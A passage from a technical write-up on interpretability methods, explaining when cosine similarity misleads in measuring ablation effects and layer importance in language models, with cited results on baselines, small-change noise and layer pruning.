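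Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates just because it varies more. Standardising made the cosines agree better with people's judgements of how similar words are. Whitening makes the variance equal in every direction, but it can inflate directions that contain mostly noise. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that full whitening made every model tested worse, while removing a single direction gave small, reliable improvements in models with a large average vector. These tests concern the meaning of words and texts, so they don't show which correction is best for measuring the effects of an ablation.

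Another option is to leave the vectors unchanged and subtract the chance level from their cosine similarity. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) calculates the chance level as the average cosine between randomly sampled words.

Researchers can get a similar baseline for predicted and measured changes by pairing the predicted change for one source with the measured change for another. Subtracting the clean activations already removes any constant vector, but if almost any disturbance pushes the stream along the same direction, a prediction for the wrong source will still look fairly accurate. A cosine of 0.8 for the correct pairs is strong evidence if mismatched pairs average 0.01, but much weaker if they average 0.6. Centring the changes would be riskier here, because an ablation may shift the target in the same way on every prompt, and centring would discard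 that part of the effect.

### Very small changes

The cosine becomes unreliable when one of the vectors is very short, because a small error can then change that vector's direction a lot. For example, if a predicted change has exactly the right direction but the measurement includes an error of length 0.1 at right angles to the true change, the cosine falls below 1, and it falls further the shorter the true change is.

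| Length of the true change | Cosine between prediction and measurement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |

Rounding is one source of such errors. The widely used bfloat16 format can change each coordinate by up to about 0.4%, so a stream of length 100 could have an error of length 0.4. If an ablation changes the stream by less than that, the direction of the measured change may be mostly noise. If the ablation leaves the stream unchanged, as it does at tokens before the source, the cosine is undefined.

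An average over tokens gives these unreliable cosines the same weight as the rest. With $p_i$ for the predicted and $m_i$ for the measured change at token $i$, a researcher can instead calculate one cosine for all tokens together:

$$
\frac{\sum_i p_i\cdot m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert p_i\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert m_i\rVert^2}}
$$

Tokens with tiny changes then have little effect on the result. Unlike the average of separate cosines, this version also falls if the predicted changes have the wrong relative sizes across tokens.

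### Small changes that matter to the target

A cosine near 1 between clean and ablated activations is weak evidence that an ablation doesn't matter. Suppose the normalised input to a neuron changes from (10, 0) to (10, 0.5). The cosine between the two inputs is 0.999, but if the neuron's weights are (0, 5), the weighted sum of its inputs rises from 0 to 2.5, which could be enough to activate it.

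Quemy demonstrated the same problem on the output of GPT-2 small. He added vectors 5% as long as the typical stream to the final residual stream and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered next-token probabilities. It averaged 6.0 nats along the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive, 0.56 along eight random directions, and 0.12 along the eight directions with the most variance. If the added vectors were at right angles to the stream, the cosine between the original and altered streams would be about 0.999 in all three cases.

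The same weakness affects a popular way of choosing which layers to remove from a model. This method calculates the cosine between the stream entering a layer and the stream leaving it, and treats the layer as unimportant if the two are almost parallel. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) proves that such a layer can be essential. For any cosine value just below 1, the paper constructs a transformer that answers every example correctly, but answers none correctly if the layer with the highest cosine is removed. The construction works because later layers amplify the small change that this layer makes.

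They found a case of this in OLMo, a trained language model. Layer 16 hardly changes the direction of the stream, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% on ten datasets. Across the middle layers of three models, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was moderate in Pythia (−0.46), weak in Mistral (−0.23) and weaker in OLMo (−0.15). Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. With 28 layers to rank, random guessing would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Many of the cosine's errors were small, however, and they count 53.6% of cases as substantial errors.

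Cosine similarity ignores length. This matters less when comparing residual streams than when comparing layers' contributions, because later layers normalise the stream before using it. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that, at one layer, changing the stream's length affected the output about a tenth as much as changing its direction. A layer's contribution, however, joins the stream before normalisation, so its length can affect the stream's direction. If an ablation triples a contribution's length without changing its direction, the cosine similarity between the clean and ablated contributions is 1, but the stream's direction changes unless the contribution lies along it.
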